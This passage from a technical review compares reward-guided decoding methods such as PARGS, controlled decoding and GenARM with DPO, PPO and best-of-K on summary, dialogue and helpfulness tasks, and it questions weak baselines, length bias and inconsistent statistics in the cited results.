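| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4 compared PARGS with the strongest rivals. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that PARGS won, tied and lost:

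| Rival | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59 / 1 / 40 | 27 / 14 / 59 | 65 / 7 / 28 |
| PPO | 56 / 0 / 44 | not tested | not tested |
| Best-of-10 | 55 / 0 / 45 | 36 / 11 / 53 | 29 / 19 / 52 |

On summaries, the rewards of PARGS and PPO differed by only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.3. On dialogue, DPO's lead in reward was also well within the error, but GPT-4 preferred DPO's answers about twice as often as those of PARGS. On UltraFeedback, PARGS beat DPO on both reward and GPT-4 preference. Six human raters also favoured PARGS, with 12 wins, 5 ties and 3 losses in 20 evaluations.

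The two wins over DPO are less impressive than they look because the DPO runs were probably weak. PPO scored 1.6 points higher than DPO on summaries, although in theory both aim at the same distribution. On UltraFeedback, DPO did worse than the model it started from. Rashid and colleagues trained DPO for one epoch with LoRA and report one set of training settings for each model, but they tried 15 combinations of reward weight and shortlist size for PARGS on summaries.

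The DPO answers may also have been shorter. When asked how the Monkey King fought a vampire, the DPO model wrote one 13-word sentence that named the novel but didn't describe the fight. PARGS wrote about 60 words, including a named villain and a magic sword. A judge that favours detail will prefer the longer answer even if the detail is inaccurate.

Two inconsistencies make small differences in these tables hard to trust. With a reward weight of 1.5 and 10 candidate tokens, PARGS scored 3.88 on summaries in the test of 15 combinations, but 2.36 in the main comparison, which seems to use the same settings. That 1.5-point gap is as large as the lead of PARGS over DPO. The second inconsistency is in the one-sided tests of whether PARGS beat a rival on dialogue, where the p-value was 0.99 for DPO and 0.89 for best-of-10. A value near 1 is evidence that the rival was better, so the evidence is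 stronger for DPO, even though best-of-10 led PARGS by about 12 times as much as DPO did.

### CD against PPO, DPO and IPO at equal divergence

A comparison at a single setting can't show whether a method is better or just applied more strongly. Mudgal and colleagues therefore varied the strength of every method and compared the results at the same KL divergence from the frozen model, PaLM 2-XXS. For PPO, DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), they trained several models with different penalties and learning rates. IPO is a variant of DPO with extra regularisation to keep the model from degenerating. During DPO and IPO training, the model generated two answers to each prompt, which were ranked by reward, so every method learned from the same reward.

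With answer length as the reward, CD did better than PPO, DPO and IPO even when it steered token by token. Length suits token-level steering unusually well because a decoder can control it largely through the token that ends an answer. With helpfulness and harmlessness as the reward, only blockwise CD-Q did much better than PPO and IPO. On summaries, blockwise CD-Q also beat IPO, the only fine-tuned method in that comparison. Best-of-K did at least as well as blockwise CD-Q on all three rewards.

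These results are surprising because PPO is trained to approach p*, and no distribution over whole answers has a higher average reward than p* at the same divergence. If best-of-K earns more reward than PPO at equal divergence, PPO has not reached p*. One possible reason is that training was short, at half an epoch for length and one epoch for helpfulness and harmlessness. Mudgal and colleagues cite earlier work with the same finding, so the problem isn't specific to their runs.

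The upper bound on the blockwise decoder's divergence put CD at a disadvantage, because it can overstate how far the text moved from the base model's output. But if the judge, PaLM 2-L, rates long answers more highly, some of CD's advantage over PPO and IPO may come from the extra length that the helpfulness and harmlessness reward produced.

### GenARM against DPO

Xu and colleagues trained both GenARM and DPO from the LLaMA-7B SFT model for one epoch on HH-RLHF with LoRA. They then used GPT-4 to compare each decoding method with DPO on 300 prompts. One of these methods, Transfer-Q, generates 20 more tokens after each candidate token and scores the result.

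| Method | Won against DPO | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |
| Cascade reward sampling | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% |
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% |

With ties counted as half a win, GenARM scored 51.4 per cent against DPO. The standard error with 300 prompts is about 2.8 points, so the two are level. Xu and colleagues report error margins below half a point, which probably reflect repeated judging of the same answers. The other three methods, which score unfinished text with an ordinary reward model, clearly lost to DPO.

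DPO might have done better with more tuning. Xu and colleagues report one learning rate for it, ten times the rate that Rashid and colleagues used for their LoRA runs. GenARM's decoding rule also lowers the effective temperature, which may account for part of its score. Running the DPO model at a lower temperature would show whether it also improves.

The Tulu 2 models provide a stronger baseline and allow SFT, DPO and decoding to be compared on one task. Their developers released an SFT model and a DPO model at each size, so the DPO baselines don't depend on Xu and colleagues' own training. In direct comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, GenARM with its 7-billion-parameter scorer beat DPO at 7 and 13 billion parameters and narrowly lost at 70 billion.

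The choice of reference answers changed some of these results. The earlier finding that GenARM closed more than 70 per cent of the gap between SFT and DPO at 70 billion parameters came from comparisons with the smallest SFT model's answers. Against GPT-4's answers, GenARM closed just over 60 per cent of the gap in the length-corrected win rate and 50 per cent in the raw one.

The length correction affected best-of-16 even more. With GPT-4 as the reference, best-of-16 beat both GenARM and the 70-billion DPO model on the length-corrected measure. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the correction rewarding best-of-16's answers for being much shorter than GPT-4's. GenARM still won on the raw measure and in direct comparisons with best-of-16. A claim that decoding beats or loses to DPO by a few points therefore needs the raw and length-corrected win rates, along with the average answer length.

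ARGS wrote gibberish in this test at its usual weight of 1.5, so Xu and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.4, the largest value that avoided the problem. They chose this value to keep the text coherent, and an even smaller weight might have given better answers.

### Steering a model that has already had preference optimisation

Preference optimisation and controlled decoding can be combined. If preference optimisation with reward weight λ₁ works perfectly, the tuned model gives each answer y a probability proportional to p(y) · exp(λ₁ · r(y)). Steering that model exactly, with the same reward and a weight of λ₂, multiplies this by exp(λ₂ · r(y)), which gives the target distribution for the weight λ₁ + λ₂.

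*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) steers an already aligned model further during decoding. The paper's reason for the extra steering is that even p* can favour a likely answer over a better one. In the earlier example, with rewards of 1 and 2, a model tuned perfectly at λ = 1 still prefers the worse answer. Steering it with a further weight of 1.5 makes the better answer 1.4 times as likely as the worse one.

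When Mudgal and colleagues steered a DPO-tuned model with blockwise CD-Q, 8 samples per block performed as well as 32 on the original model. The combination therefore needed a quarter of the generated text, but it also required a DPO training run. It slightly outperformed CD-Q alone at larger divergences.

That narrow lead may come from how the divergence was added up. Mudgal and colleagues put the total at about 5, with 2.5 between the original model and the DPO model and 2.5 from CD-Q. But KL divergences don't add in this way when both stages push towards the same reward. If the original model's rewards were normally distributed and both stages followed the exact formula, two stages of 2.5 would give a total divergence of 10. The bound for blockwise decoding may overstate CD-Q's share, which would offset some of the undercount. The saving in samples is the firmer result, although it also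 assumes that the two systems are at the same divergence.

Best-of-K is a simpler way to add decoding to a tuned model. To make the comparison fair in computing terms, Mudgal and colleagues compared blockwise CD-Q on the frozen model with best-of-K on a DPO model, using the same K (4, 8 or 16 samples) for both. With answer length as the reward, CD-Q did better at every K, and its lead grew with K. They conclude that blockwise CD-Q is strictly better than DPO, even at a fixed computing budget.

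The evidence for that conclusion is narrow. CD-Q's scorer predicted outcomes most accurately when the reward was length, and that reward had no errors that could mislead it. On helpfulness and harmlessness, CD-Q and best-of-K with K = 4 performed equally well on the same DPO-tuned model. Best-of-K is the easier choice for that task because it needs no prefix scorer. Steering also does not help every tuned chat model, since CD failed on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

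### Instability during training

Khanov and colleagues present decoding as a way to avoid PPO's unstable training, but some of that instability has the same cause as the noise in token-level steering. Both methods have to act on single tokens, while human preferences apply to whole answers.

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO on HH-RLHF, using a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and varied how they divided each answer's reward. Standard RLHF gives the whole answer one reward, while other methods split that reward among the tokens in the hope that more detailed feedback makes learning easier. Chen and colleagues found that token-level splitting was more likely to become unstable early in training when the learning rate was high, and that these methods collapsed at still higher learning rates. They argue that the split amplifies errors in the reward model.

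Their own method first divides the reward among sentences by replacing each sentence with several variants and measuring how much the reward changes. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within limits that keep any one token from dominating. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the resulting model won about 53 per cent of comparisons against a model trained with standard RLHF and lost 36.5 per cent.

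The version that split only by token ended with a higher reward than the version that split only by sentence, which was steadier at the start. Blockwise decoders make a similar trade-off, giving up some control over single tokens to get more reliable scores.

If a fine-tuning or preference optimisation run collapses, the computation is wasted, but the builder can see the collapse and discard the model before anyone uses it. A steered decoder can fail on any new prompt after release, although its operator can lower the reward weight immediately without retraining.
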